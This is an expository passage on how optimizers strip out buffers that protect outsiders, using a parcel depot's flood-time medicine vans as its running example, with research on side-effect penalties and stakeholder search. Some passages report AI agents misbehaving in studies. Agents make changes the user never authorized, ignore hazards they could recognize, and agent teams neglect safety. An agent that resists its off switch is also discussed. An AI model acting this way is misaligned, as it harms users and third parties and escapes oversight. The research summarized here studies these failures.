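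The fourth step is to look for places that have already removed the same buffer. The firm itself had no spare vans between the first sale and the arrival of the new software, when it had ten and needed all ten. If the river flooded in those months, the villagers know what happened. Another depot that runs without spares would also be worth a visit, but the manager should talk to its neighbours as well as its staff, who may not have noticed any harm. She should also ask whether that depot is comparable. Depots that cut first may have done so because they had the least to lose, perhaps being nowhere near a river.

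Then she simulates a rare surge. Suppose each van has a 5 percent chance of being off the road on any given day, independently of the others, and on a flood day the depot needs eight vans for parcels and one for medicine. With ten vans, it can cover both on 91 percent of flood days. With nine, it can cover both only when every van is working, which happens 63 percent of the time. With eight, it can never cover both, so medicine gets through only if someone lets parcels wait.

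Those figures are for an ordinary day, and a flood day is probably different. If high water raises each van's chance of being off the road to 20 percent, even the ten-van depot can cover both parcels and medicine on only 38 percent of flood days. But closed roads may also leave fewer parcels to deliver. If seven vans can handle them, and vans are as reliable as usual, a depot with eight vans has one free for medicine 66 percent of the time, and a depot with ten does 99 percent of the time. The manager could ask drivers what they remember of past floods to help choose between these assumptions.

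Finally, she tries a small, reversible cut. Instead of selling two vans, the firm parks one for a year, keeps it insured and logs every request for medicine, including those it can't meet. It also decides in advance what result would require it to put the van back on the road, because warnings don't help if nobody has to act on them. Louisville's school district received thousands of complaints before its new bus timetable began and went ahead anyway.

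### Why a pilot can miss the harm

Companies often skip the first five steps and rely on a pilot. A pilot is useful for finding harm to the people it measures, usually the firm's own staff and customers. A year of data on on-time parcels would not show whether anyone else had trouble getting insulin.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, explain why developers miss this kind of harm. Developers notice a side effect fairly easily when it stops a system from finishing its task, but it is much harder to spot at the design stage when the task still succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, designers have carefully tested a self-driving car for yielding to pedestrians, but it may still drive through a puddle at full speed and soak people on the pavement, because that is the fastest way to get its passenger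 to the destination. Conditions in use may also differ from those in the tests. For example, robot vacuum cleaners caught the hair of people lying on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the machines were in use in Asia.

Saisubramanian and colleagues discuss learning from users' feedback after a system is deployed. That may help the passenger, but the soaked pedestrian is not a user and has no obvious way to report what happened.

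Even a pilot that measures effects on outsiders can mislead if the change being tested also affects the comparison group. Suppose two neighbouring depots each receive 100 requests for medicine in a flood season and normally meet 95. The firm cuts vans at one depot and uses the other as a comparison. The first depot could now meet only 65 requests without help, so it borrows a van from the second, and each depot meets 80. Comparing the depots shows no difference, but together they met 160 requests instead of 190. The same could happen if a crowded hospital diverted ambulances to the hospital that researchers were using as its comparison.

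Borrowing also makes a pilot look safer than the full change, which would leave no depot with a van to lend. A better design would cut vans across a whole region, compare it with a distant region and track every village in both. But the firm may have only four or five regions, which would make it harder to tell an effect from chance.

The hardest problem is that many buffers matter only in rare surges. If each trial has the same independent probability p of causing harm, the chance that n trials pass without a case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

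n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Under the *rule of three*, if n trials produce no cases, the firm can rule out any harm rate above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a case, or about 47,000 in total if one case turns up.

If each day at a depot counts as a trial, one depot would need 82 years to reach 30,000 trials. Forty depots could get there in about two years, but a single storm can flood many of them at once, so their results on the same day are not independent. An overall rate also may not show where the harm falls. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a side effect may be rare across all uses but frequent in a small subset of them, and at the depot that subset might be three villages.

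Counting only flood days is more informative, but there are few of them. Suppose the firm parks a van for a year, the river floods on three days and no request for medicine goes unmet. The rule of three is too rough for only three days, but by the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), the firm has ruled out only failure rates above 63 percent per flood day. The trial can detect frequent harms and test whether the log works. For rarer harms, the firm has to rely on the simulation and on places that have already made the same cut.

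### A framework for missing stakeholders

Nokhiz and colleagues, who gave the water-cooler example, propose a more formal way to search. Analysts start with the optimization as the firm first wrote it. They list the *internal stakeholders*, who usually set the objective and constraints, and the *external stakeholders*, who feel the effects without a direct say, along with what each group wants. They label each unplanned effect a benefit or a drawback and identify the poor practice that caused it. They then choose a way to measure the effect, consider how it might feed back through the wider system, and decide at which of four layers to include it.

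| Layer | What belongs there | What it could mean at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Resources and direct actions | Add the villagers' losses to the cost of each fleet size |
| Regulatory | Rules, taxes and subsidies | The council pays the firm to keep a van for floods |
| Supervisory | Monitoring and correction | Log unmet requests and bring a van back if they rise |
| Strategic | Long-term goals | Make flood cover one of the firm's aims |

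At the physical layer, for instance, the firm would minimize

f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x),

where f(x) is its original cost, E⁻ and E⁺ are the unplanned drawbacks and benefits to others, and γ and δ are the weights it gives them. The medicine runs belong in E⁺.

Nokhiz and colleagues describe three kinds of poor practice and match each to the layer where its remedy belongs. *Ignorance* is a lack of knowledge about the system, as when managers scheduled visits to the water cooler without considering what employees did there. The remedy belongs to the supervisory layer, because someone has to watch for what the original plan missed. *Error* is a false assumption, as when a company trains a hiring program on past decisions, assuming they were fair. The remedy is a rule at the regulatory layer that every group's hiring rate must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. *Immediacy of interests*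 means putting quick gains ahead of avoiding later harm. For example, a company uses heavy discounts to raise quarterly sales, which can teach customers to wait for the next promotion. The remedy, at the strategic layer, is to add the long-term welfare of the company and its customers to the objective.

The distinction is useful at the depot because a search can't fix all three. The first sale came from ignorance, which talking to the drivers would have fixed. If the manager wrongly believes that the council has its own flood vehicles, a phone call may correct the error. But if she knows about the medicine runs and still wants this year's saving, more searching won't change her decision.

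Nokhiz and colleagues worked through all three cases on paper. They did not test whether a team using the framework finds more of the affected people than a team without it, or whether their choice of layer leads to better results. They also identified the external stakeholders from earlier research on offices, hiring and marketing, but no such research exists on the villages across the river. They concede that finding every stakeholder "remains a challenge", and the rest of the framework depends on this step.

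### Inferring preferences from the present state

A program could also look for clues in how people have left things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice has told to go to a purple door across the room. A vase stands in the way, and she forgot to mention it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, and she probably would have broken it by now if she didn't care about it.

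To turn this idea into a calculation, let s₀ be the state in which the robot finds the room and let θ be a set of weights describing what Alice might value. The likelihood of that state is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every past sequence of states and actions τ that could have ended in s₀. The probability of each sequence is

p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × ∏ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

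The first factor inside the product is the chance that someone with values θ would take action aₜ in state sₜ. In the model, Alice acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better. The second factor is the chance that the action leads to the next state. The robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely and adds those inferred values to its instructions.

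Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase and had a 50 percent chance of missing it on each crossing, the chance that it would still be intact is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If she did care and avoided it 99 percent of the time, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. An intact vase is therefore more than 900 times as likely if she cares.

Shah and colleagues compared the method in small simulated worlds with a robot that followed only its stated reward and two robots that were also penalized for side effects. One of these two was penalized for changing any feature of the room, and the other for making states harder to reach.

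| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost states | Inference from the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, stated in the reward | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
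| Train needs a battery, not stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for any change broke the toy train to stop its position from changing. The inferring robot ignored the train's position, which gave no information about Alice, and left the train alone. In the apple test, the same robot saw two apples in a basket and began picking more.

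Its one failure matters most for protective slack. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, it was equally likely to survive whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken it.

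Accidental protection at the depot is like the distant vase. If nobody has reviewed the fleet for ten years, the depot is equally likely to have two idle vans whether or not anyone values them. If the firm had reviewed the fleet every year and kept the vans each time, their presence would give a program some evidence, but mainly of what the firm wanted. The villagers have never been able to add or remove a van, so the size of the fleet is almost no evidence of what they want. Shah and colleagues describe the same limit with oxygen. People want breathable air, but they did not put the oxygen there, so the method would not infer that they want to keep it.

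People with little power face a worse problem, because the method may mistake their situation for a choice. It could infer that a village that has never had a pharmacy doesn't want one. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a mild version of this problem in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot can't easily tell how clean he would like it to be. They stress that a program has to separate what people deliberately arranged from what they could not control.

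Lindner and colleagues also removed some of the method's technical limits. The original program considered every possible past, which is feasible only in a tiny world. It also relied on a list of features supplied by the researchers, such as the number of broken vases. That list is a serious obstacle for a search, because someone would have to include insulin deliveries before the program could learn that they mattered. The later version learned its own features and sampled possible pasts by simulating backwards from the present. From a single snapshot of a simulated robot balancing on its front leg, it inferred how the robot must have moved and reproduced the skill. These experiments tested how well the program copied a skill, not whether it left anything valuable undamaged. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) also removed the assumption that the program knows how long people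 have been acting.

### Using AI to list the people affected

An *impact assessment* is a document an organization writes before a change, describing what harm the change could do and how to limit it. American federal agencies must publish privacy assessments for systems that collect personal information, and European data protection law requires something similar. Someone preparing a privacy assessment does part of the search for protective slack, but only for one kind of harm. A privacy assessment of the depot's software would cover customers' addresses but not the river.

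These documents take time and expertise to write, and AI might be able to help. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave five language models descriptions of systems from 73 published American privacy assessments and asked for up to ten risks for each system. Another model compared the answers with the 451 risks that the agencies had documented. GPT-5.4 mini performed best when instructed to reason step by step. It found 42 percent of the documented risks, and 44 percent of the risks it suggested matched a documented one. Risks taken from a different, randomly chosen assessment would have scored about 19 percent on both measures.

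The kinds of risk the models missed are more worrying than the average. Across all five, they missed 30.5 percent of risks about security breaches and unauthorized access, but 91.2 percent of risks about people being unable to see, correct or challenge what an agency holds on them. People in that position have few ways to draw attention to a mistake afterwards. However, the comparison treats the agencies' assessments as complete, so a model would have lost marks for identifying a real risk that the agency had missed.

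*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested the search for affected groups more directly, by having models predict which of 12 broad groups, such as model developers, a new AI policy would affect. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best privacy score above is equivalent to 0.40. The best scores of two large models were 0.42 and 0.43, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on earlier policies reached 0.62.

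Showing the large models similar past policies raised their scores slightly, but it also made them miss more of the affected groups. The higher scores aren't worth the extra misses in this kind of search, because a false lead may take one phone call to rule out, while a missed group may lose its protection. The small model's success suggests that a record of past cuts and the people they harmed would be valuable training material. However, a model that chooses from a list of 12 groups can't identify an affected group outside that list. Some of the correct answers were also labelled automatically, which makes the scores less certain.

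Open-ended lists avoid the fixed menu but also have gaps. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, to name the stakeholders in a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. On average it named about seven of the 12 on the researchers' list, and the seven varied from run to run. Repeating the question would fill only some of the gaps, because the model was consistently good at naming people and organizations that a planner could talk to and weak on external systems and the environment. If each run had instead picked seven at random, three runs together would have missed fewer than one of the 12 on average.

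People can also shorten a list too soon. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes asking GPT-4o for three groups of users, three directly affected groups and three indirectly affected groups, which could leave out a small group like the villagers. In *ECHO* (2025), a list for a bank's AI system includes applicants' families and friends. For a hiring system, the researchers cut the list to applicants, marginalized applicants, the developer and the hiring company to keep their survey manageable. That may be reasonable for a survey, but a firm looking for outsiders should keep the long list until it has checked each entry.

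The largest comparison between AI and the people affected comes from American rulemaking, in which agencies publish proposed regulations and invite comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked models to comment on proposals in 558 cases and compared their comments with those people had written. With basic instructions, 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one that a real commenter had made, and the models found 27 to 40 percent of the commenters' points. Asking each model to play seven kinds of commenter, such as a labour union or a company, raised the share of commenters' points found to between 46 and 60 percent, mostly because the models wrote far more. The models' unmatched points may include good new ideas. The share of commenters' points found is more relevant to a search for protective slack, because it shows how much a firm would miss if it asked only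 the model.

The models commented on 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, compared with 46 percent for all the human commenters together. This suggests that AI could help with the manager's first step, listing line by line what a plan would shrink. The models were much worse at reproducing what people knew from their own lives. Arguments from experience made up 5.8 percent of human points and 0.8 percent of GPT-5 mini's. About three-quarters of labour unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But even a much better model couldn't know that a van came to a particular village last March if nobody had recorded it.

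Asking the public can reveal such facts, and agencies do use what they learn. Spangher and colleagues estimate that when a comment matched a provision newly added to a final rule, the agency had adopted the comment's wording 26 percent of the time. The depot's manager could put up a notice in the village shops. "We plan to sell two vans" would probably get no replies, because the villagers don't know that their medicine came in a spare van. She would have to mention the flood deliveries, which she can do only if she has already talked to the drivers.

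## Making an optimizer leave protection in place

Suppose the manager has learned about the medicine runs from the drivers. The routing program has no record of them, so next month it will again recommend selling two of the ten vans. To prevent that, she has to change either the program's instructions or the costs it takes into account.

### A floor under a known buffer

The most direct change is a *floor*, a constraint that keeps a buffer at or above a set level. If the manager adds F ≥ 10, where F is the number of vans the firm owns, the program keeps ten vans however much selling some would save. If an idle van costs £6,000 a year, the floor costs the firm £12,000 a year for two idle vans. The floor's shadow price is £6,000 per van, so every budget review will show the firm's cost of protection without showing its value to the villages.

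Whoever sets a floor has to know that the buffer matters, how much of it is enough, and how to check that it is there. The check is easy to get wrong, because two vans with flat batteries or no drivers still satisfy F ≥ 10. The manager could instead require that one working van and a driver be free within an hour whenever the river passes its flood mark. This takes more effort to check, but it rules out vans that can't be used.

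A floor protects only the buffers it covers. If the program can't sell vans, it may still cut the spare diesel that the care home borrows. Floors also go out of date. If the council builds a bridge above flood level, the firm will keep paying £12,000 a year until somebody removes the rule.

### A price on harm

A *Pigouvian charge*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes whoever causes an externality pay for it. If losing a van costs the villages £8,000 a year, the council charges the firm £8,000 a year for each van it sells, and the program includes the charge as a cost. A charge on side-street drivers in the two-road example would work the same way. The council has to know how much harm a sale does, but it doesn't need to know what keeping a van costs, because the firm knows that and will sell only if it saves more than the villages lose.

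Whether a charge or a floor works better depends largely on how the harm grows as more vans are sold. Suppose a larger depot has four spare vans, and the council is choosing between a charge of £8,000 per van sold and a floor of two spare vans. It doesn't know whether keeping a spare van costs the firm £4,000 or £12,000 a year. If the harm grows steadily, each sale costs the villages £8,000. If it grows sharply, the first two sales cost them £1,000 each, but the third and fourth cost £100,000 each because medicine stops getting through. The table shows the combined yearly loss to the firm and the villages, compared with the best possible choice.

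| How harm grows | Firm's cost of keeping a van | Loss with the charge | Loss with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | £4,000 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Evenly | £12,000 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Sharply after two sales | £4,000 | £6,000 | £0 |
| Sharply after two sales | £12,000 | £176,000 | £0 |

When harm grows evenly, the charge gives the right result whatever the firm's costs are, while the floor keeps two vans even though the best number is either four or none. When harm jumps, the charge can fail badly, because a firm that saves £12,000 on each van it sells will pay £8,000 for each of the four and sell them all. The council could fix this by charging £1,000 for each of the first two vans and £100,000 for each of the others, but it would then need to know where the jump is, as it would to set the floor.

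If the council isn't sure where the jump is, it should add a margin to the floor. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the villages need three vans instead of two. Keeping a third van costs at most £12,000, while selling it would cost the villages about £30,000 on average, so the floor should be three. The same applies to hospital beds. The German estimate of the tipping point was uncertain by several percentage points, so a cap set exactly at the estimate would be risky.

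A charge also requires someone to trace the harm to whoever caused it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that place orders for a company, which can affect rivals, suppliers and workers who never agreed to the arrangement. Making the company pay requires a record linking each decision to the actions that followed, and a faulty agent might place forty orders before anyone looks. At the depot, a patient might go without insulin because the firm sold a van, because the surgery ran out, or because a road closed. Even if the council proves its case, the money goes to the council, and the villagers are no safer unless it pays for another way to deliver medicine.

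### Penalties for harm that nobody listed

A floor or a charge works only for harm that someone has already identified. For the rest, researchers have tried giving agents a general reason to avoid disturbing their surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, argue that constraints suit cases where designers know exactly what to avoid, but are too rigid as a general rule. A ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead:

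r(s, a) − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the penalty compares s with. The function d measures how far the agent has moved the world from that baseline, and β sets how large the penalty is for that change.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, asks how much harder it has become for the agent to bring about other states. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent is already in state x, 0 if it can never get there, and somewhere in between if the trip takes time. With N possible states, the penalty is

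d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum covers every state x. Only losses count.

They tested it in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds laid out like a small chessboard. In one, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can take a short route that pushes the box permanently into a corner, or a longer one that pushes it aside. Suppose the agent could reach 100 arrangements of the room at first, 95 after pushing the box aside and 60 after pushing it into the corner. Ignoring travel time, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.40. If β is 10 and the extra travel time loses the agent 2 points, the detour loses 2.5 points in total and the short route loses 4, so the agent takes the detour.

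In the real test, agents with this penalty did nearly as well as possible. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed. Neither push can be fully undone, so it gave both the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route.

Computing relative reachability means comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues concede is impractical beyond gridworlds. Ten vans that can each be in any of 50 places have about 10¹⁷ possible combined states.

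### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a handful of extra goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines the penalty for taking action a in state s as

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

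R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its task, λ is the weight on the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Breaking a vase lowers the first to 4 and leaves the second alone, so the scaled penalty is 6/16, or 0.375. If λ is 0.67, the agent breaks the vase only if that adds more than 0.25 to its reward.

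The extra goals can be random, because a broken vase gets in the way of many goals, probably including whichever one the designer forgot. In Turner's gridworlds, as few as five random goals were enough. The full version passed all five tests, which included leaving a box movable, not bumping into a person and not disabling an off switch. It passed the off-switch test because the penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, and an agent that avoids being switched off becomes much better able to pursue almost any goal. But the agent is also penalized for changes that would help people.

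*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, but the reward ignored patterns of green cells that the agent could easily destroy. A single extra goal, which the program generated from random exploration, replaced the list. The table compares this agent with a standard one that had no penalty.

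| Task | Damage to green cells, compared with the standard agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

The method reduced damage in every task but never came close to eliminating it, and an agent can still do damage while learning. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

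Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other jobs. The extra reward is

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the chance that the next job is i, and D(s) is 1 when the current job ends and a small fraction before that. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if job i would take n steps. With γ = 0.99, a job ten steps away is worth about 0.90 and an impossible one is worth nothing.

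This can also give the agent a reason to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent can keep more future jobs possible by taking the food away. The solution is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and to value each job by whichever agent would take longer to finish it. If the person would have eaten the food had the agent done nothing, jobs that involve the food are worth zero whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to take the food away.

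The exact version of this method caused no side effects or interference in the four gridworlds where it could run. It ran out of memory in a fifth, which had three boxes and three coins. There, an approximate version using a neural network averaged 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

### How the baseline can preserve a bad situation

All these methods judge the agent against a baseline, and each choice of baseline has its own way of going wrong.

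The most obvious baseline is the world as the agent found it. In one gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Agents that combined this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues expected inference from the present state to have the same weakness in a changing world. At the depot, an agent penalized for departures from the starting state might obstruct the council's bridge, because the bridge would be hard to remove. And if the firm installs the program after selling the vans, the baseline is a village with no flood deliveries, so the penalty protects the situation that harms people.

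Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids the sushi problem. But Leike and colleagues warn that this baseline causes trouble when the default outcome is bad. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With this baseline, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had never acted.

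A third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It passed both the sushi and vase tests, but it can miss delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. After that, the baseline also includes a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the task instead, but leave open what the default behaviour should be.

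A buffer can also disappear through inaction. Suppose the firm leases its two spare vans and the lease ends in March unless someone renews it. If the program lets the lease lapse, the villagers lose their medicine, but the program receives no penalty under either baseline that uses inaction, because the result is the same as if it had done nothing. This is deliberate, since Krakovna and colleagues don't count as a side effect any harm that would have happened without the agent.

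### Counting what other people can still do

These penalties and rewards also depend on what *the agent* can still do. The firm loses few options by selling two vans, since it can soon replace them, but a villager who needs insulin tonight loses a great deal.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on others directly. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives

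α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

The first term is the agent's own reward. Each V is a possible *value function*, a measure of how well someone else can expect to do from s′ onward, and P(V) is the probability that V is correct. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects.

They tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each had to build a box in a locked factory that had only one key. A related formula for agents acting at the same time gave these results, with α₁ = 1:

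| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second gains 90, so the first will return it if it gives the second agent's points a weight just above 1/90. Going second only moves 8 points from the first agent to the second, so the first will do that only if the weight is above 1.

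A penalty based on the agent's own options would give it little reason to return the key, since keeping the key doesn't reduce those options. That makes *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al.) a much better fit for protecting third parties. The agent doesn't need to know how many people there are or what they can do, but it needs value functions that reflect their interests. *Be Considerate* does not address how to obtain realistic ones. If none of the value functions includes a need for insulin during a flood, the agent gives the villagers no weight, so the manager still has to find them first.

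An agent's behavior also depends on how much weight it gives to others. In another example, an agent can save time by cutting through someone's garden. It does so if it gives the gardener no weight, and walks around if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, it builds a fence, which loses it 50 points and forces a third agent to take the longer path too. One variant of the formula counts only the worst possible outcome for others, which might suit rare floods. Another gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start, so it again uses the starting state as a baseline.

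### Holding the rest still or revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that an optimizer drives unmentioned attributes to their minimum, also analysed two remedies.

The first is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. If the objective values the listed attributes correctly, any rise in the score is then an equal rise in true utility. But the rule can also block improvements. In their four-attribute example, suppose A and B are at 2.00 each and C and D at 6.78 each, for a total of 17.56. With C and D fixed, the limit of 100 leaves no room to raise A and B together, so the total stays at 17.56 when it could be 20. If C and D have already fallen to 1, the rule keeps them there. The optimizer must also avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

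The second remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each review, they list the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of shared resource. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so the scarcest attributes come first. The reviewers would start with A and B and stop the optimizer when all four attributes reached 5.

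This guarantees improvement only if the optimizer makes small changes between reviews and lowers unlisted attributes only when that helps the listed ones. Without the second condition, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the optimizer off immediately.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each review, people list only the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the others fixed. Optimizing A and C first brings both to 5 and the total to 18.78, and optimizing B and D next brings the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this process converges to the best possible state, assuming that utility and the resource limit are smooth, that no attribute has increasing returns, and that the reviewers know the sensitivities.

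When the unmentioned attributes belong to outsiders, holding C and D still protects the villagers, even if the firm doesn't care about them. Periodic revision by the firm alone wouldn't protect them, because the firm would give flood deliveries a sensitivity of zero.

Both remedies come from mathematical results about a simplified model. In the papers described here, relative reachability, future-task rewards and *Be Considerate* were shown to work only in gridworlds, and attainable utility preservation only in gridworlds and SafeLife. None of these experiments involved a real depot, hospital or road.

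### What language-model agents do

Agents built on language models have an advantage over the robots in gridworlds because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. Some developers also train them to consider outsiders. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect others. The comparison works well for deliberate protection such as fire exits, but no code covers unplanned protection such as medicine vans.

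Several recent studies test whether such agents avoid harm when their instructions don't mention it. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a vehicle must use extra fuel to avoid animals in its way. Every model ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. Earlier research had found that models' written answers tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to others. The categories don't match exactly, but the contrast suggests that a model's stated concern is a poor predictor of what it will give up to avoid harm.

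*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions. The agent can detect each hazard only by combining two facts from different screens, each harmless on its own. Agents went ahead even when they had the knowledge to recognize the danger, but did so far less often when the user stated the danger. These results favour telling an agent about the medicine runs over relying on it to infer them from fuel receipts and river levels.

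*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) had eleven models each do 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and used a program to check for changes the user had not authorized. Models made such changes in 15.2 percent of runs, ranging from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included unauthorized changes, which a test of success alone would have missed. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where models guessed instead of asking. On 115 of the tasks, a rule requiring confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent for three models, but it also lowered their completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

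However, an authorized action can still cause harm. If the manager tells an agent to sell two vans and it sells exactly two, it gets a perfect score on this kind of test, even if the sale leads to harm in the next flood.

Dividing the work among several agents can make them pay less attention to safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent split it among eight coders.

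With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they found outside their own part of the job. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help.

Naming one coder as *safety lead*, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, raised the share of caught cases by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, though the effect varied across models. A written safety specification from the manager agent alone added 15 points. Using both added 32 points and gave the most reliable result. The combination also worked best in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, though for one model it closed only part of the gap.

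All the models came from Anthropic. The instructions in both tasks stated the safety goal, so the experiments show that a named lead can keep a team from neglecting a known danger, but they did not test whether a lead would discover people nobody had mentioned. At the depot, the manager could make one agent responsible for flood deliveries and let it block any plan that leaves no van free, but she would have to tell it about the villages.

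## Deciding whether to keep, replace or remove a buffer

The manager can now make the program keep both spare vans, but she still has to decide whether it should. The two vans cost £12,000 a year. Customers, including some of the villagers, pay for them if the firm raises its prices, and the drivers pay if it holds down wages.

A buffer that protects some third parties can harm others, so finding that it protects somebody doesn't settle whether to keep it. Closing a side street protects its residents but may send the traffic past flats on the main road. Unsold groceries feed some families, but the emissions from producing them harm people who never visit the shop.

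### When removing waste makes things worse

Removing an inefficiency can make things worse when other problems remain, although people who want to cut slack often assume it does at least some good. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956. According to their *theory of the second best*, if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others can make the outcome worse.

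Markovits (2015), in *The General Theory of Second Best and Economic-Efficiency Analysis*, gives the example of a driver who should ideally round a corner at 15 miles per hour while turning the wheel 40 degrees per second. If the accelerator jams at 85 miles per hour, 40 degrees per second is almost certainly the wrong rate.

Suppose one company makes all of a chemical and pollutes a river doing so. If it sells Q tonnes a week, the price is P = 100 − Q. Each tonne costs 20 to make and does 30 of damage to people downstream. Selling one more tonne adds 100 − 2Q to the company's revenue, because it has to lower the price of every tonne to sell it. The company increases output until this added revenue equals its cost of 20, so it sells 40 tonnes at a price of 60. Competing producers would push the price down to 20 and sell 80 tonnes.

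Total welfare is what the output is worth to buyers, minus the cost of production and the damage:

W(Q) = (100Q − Q²/2) − 20Q − 30Q = 50Q − Q²/2.

| Output | Buyers' gain | Profit | Damage downstream | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (monopoly) | 800 | 1,600 | −1,200 | 1,200 |
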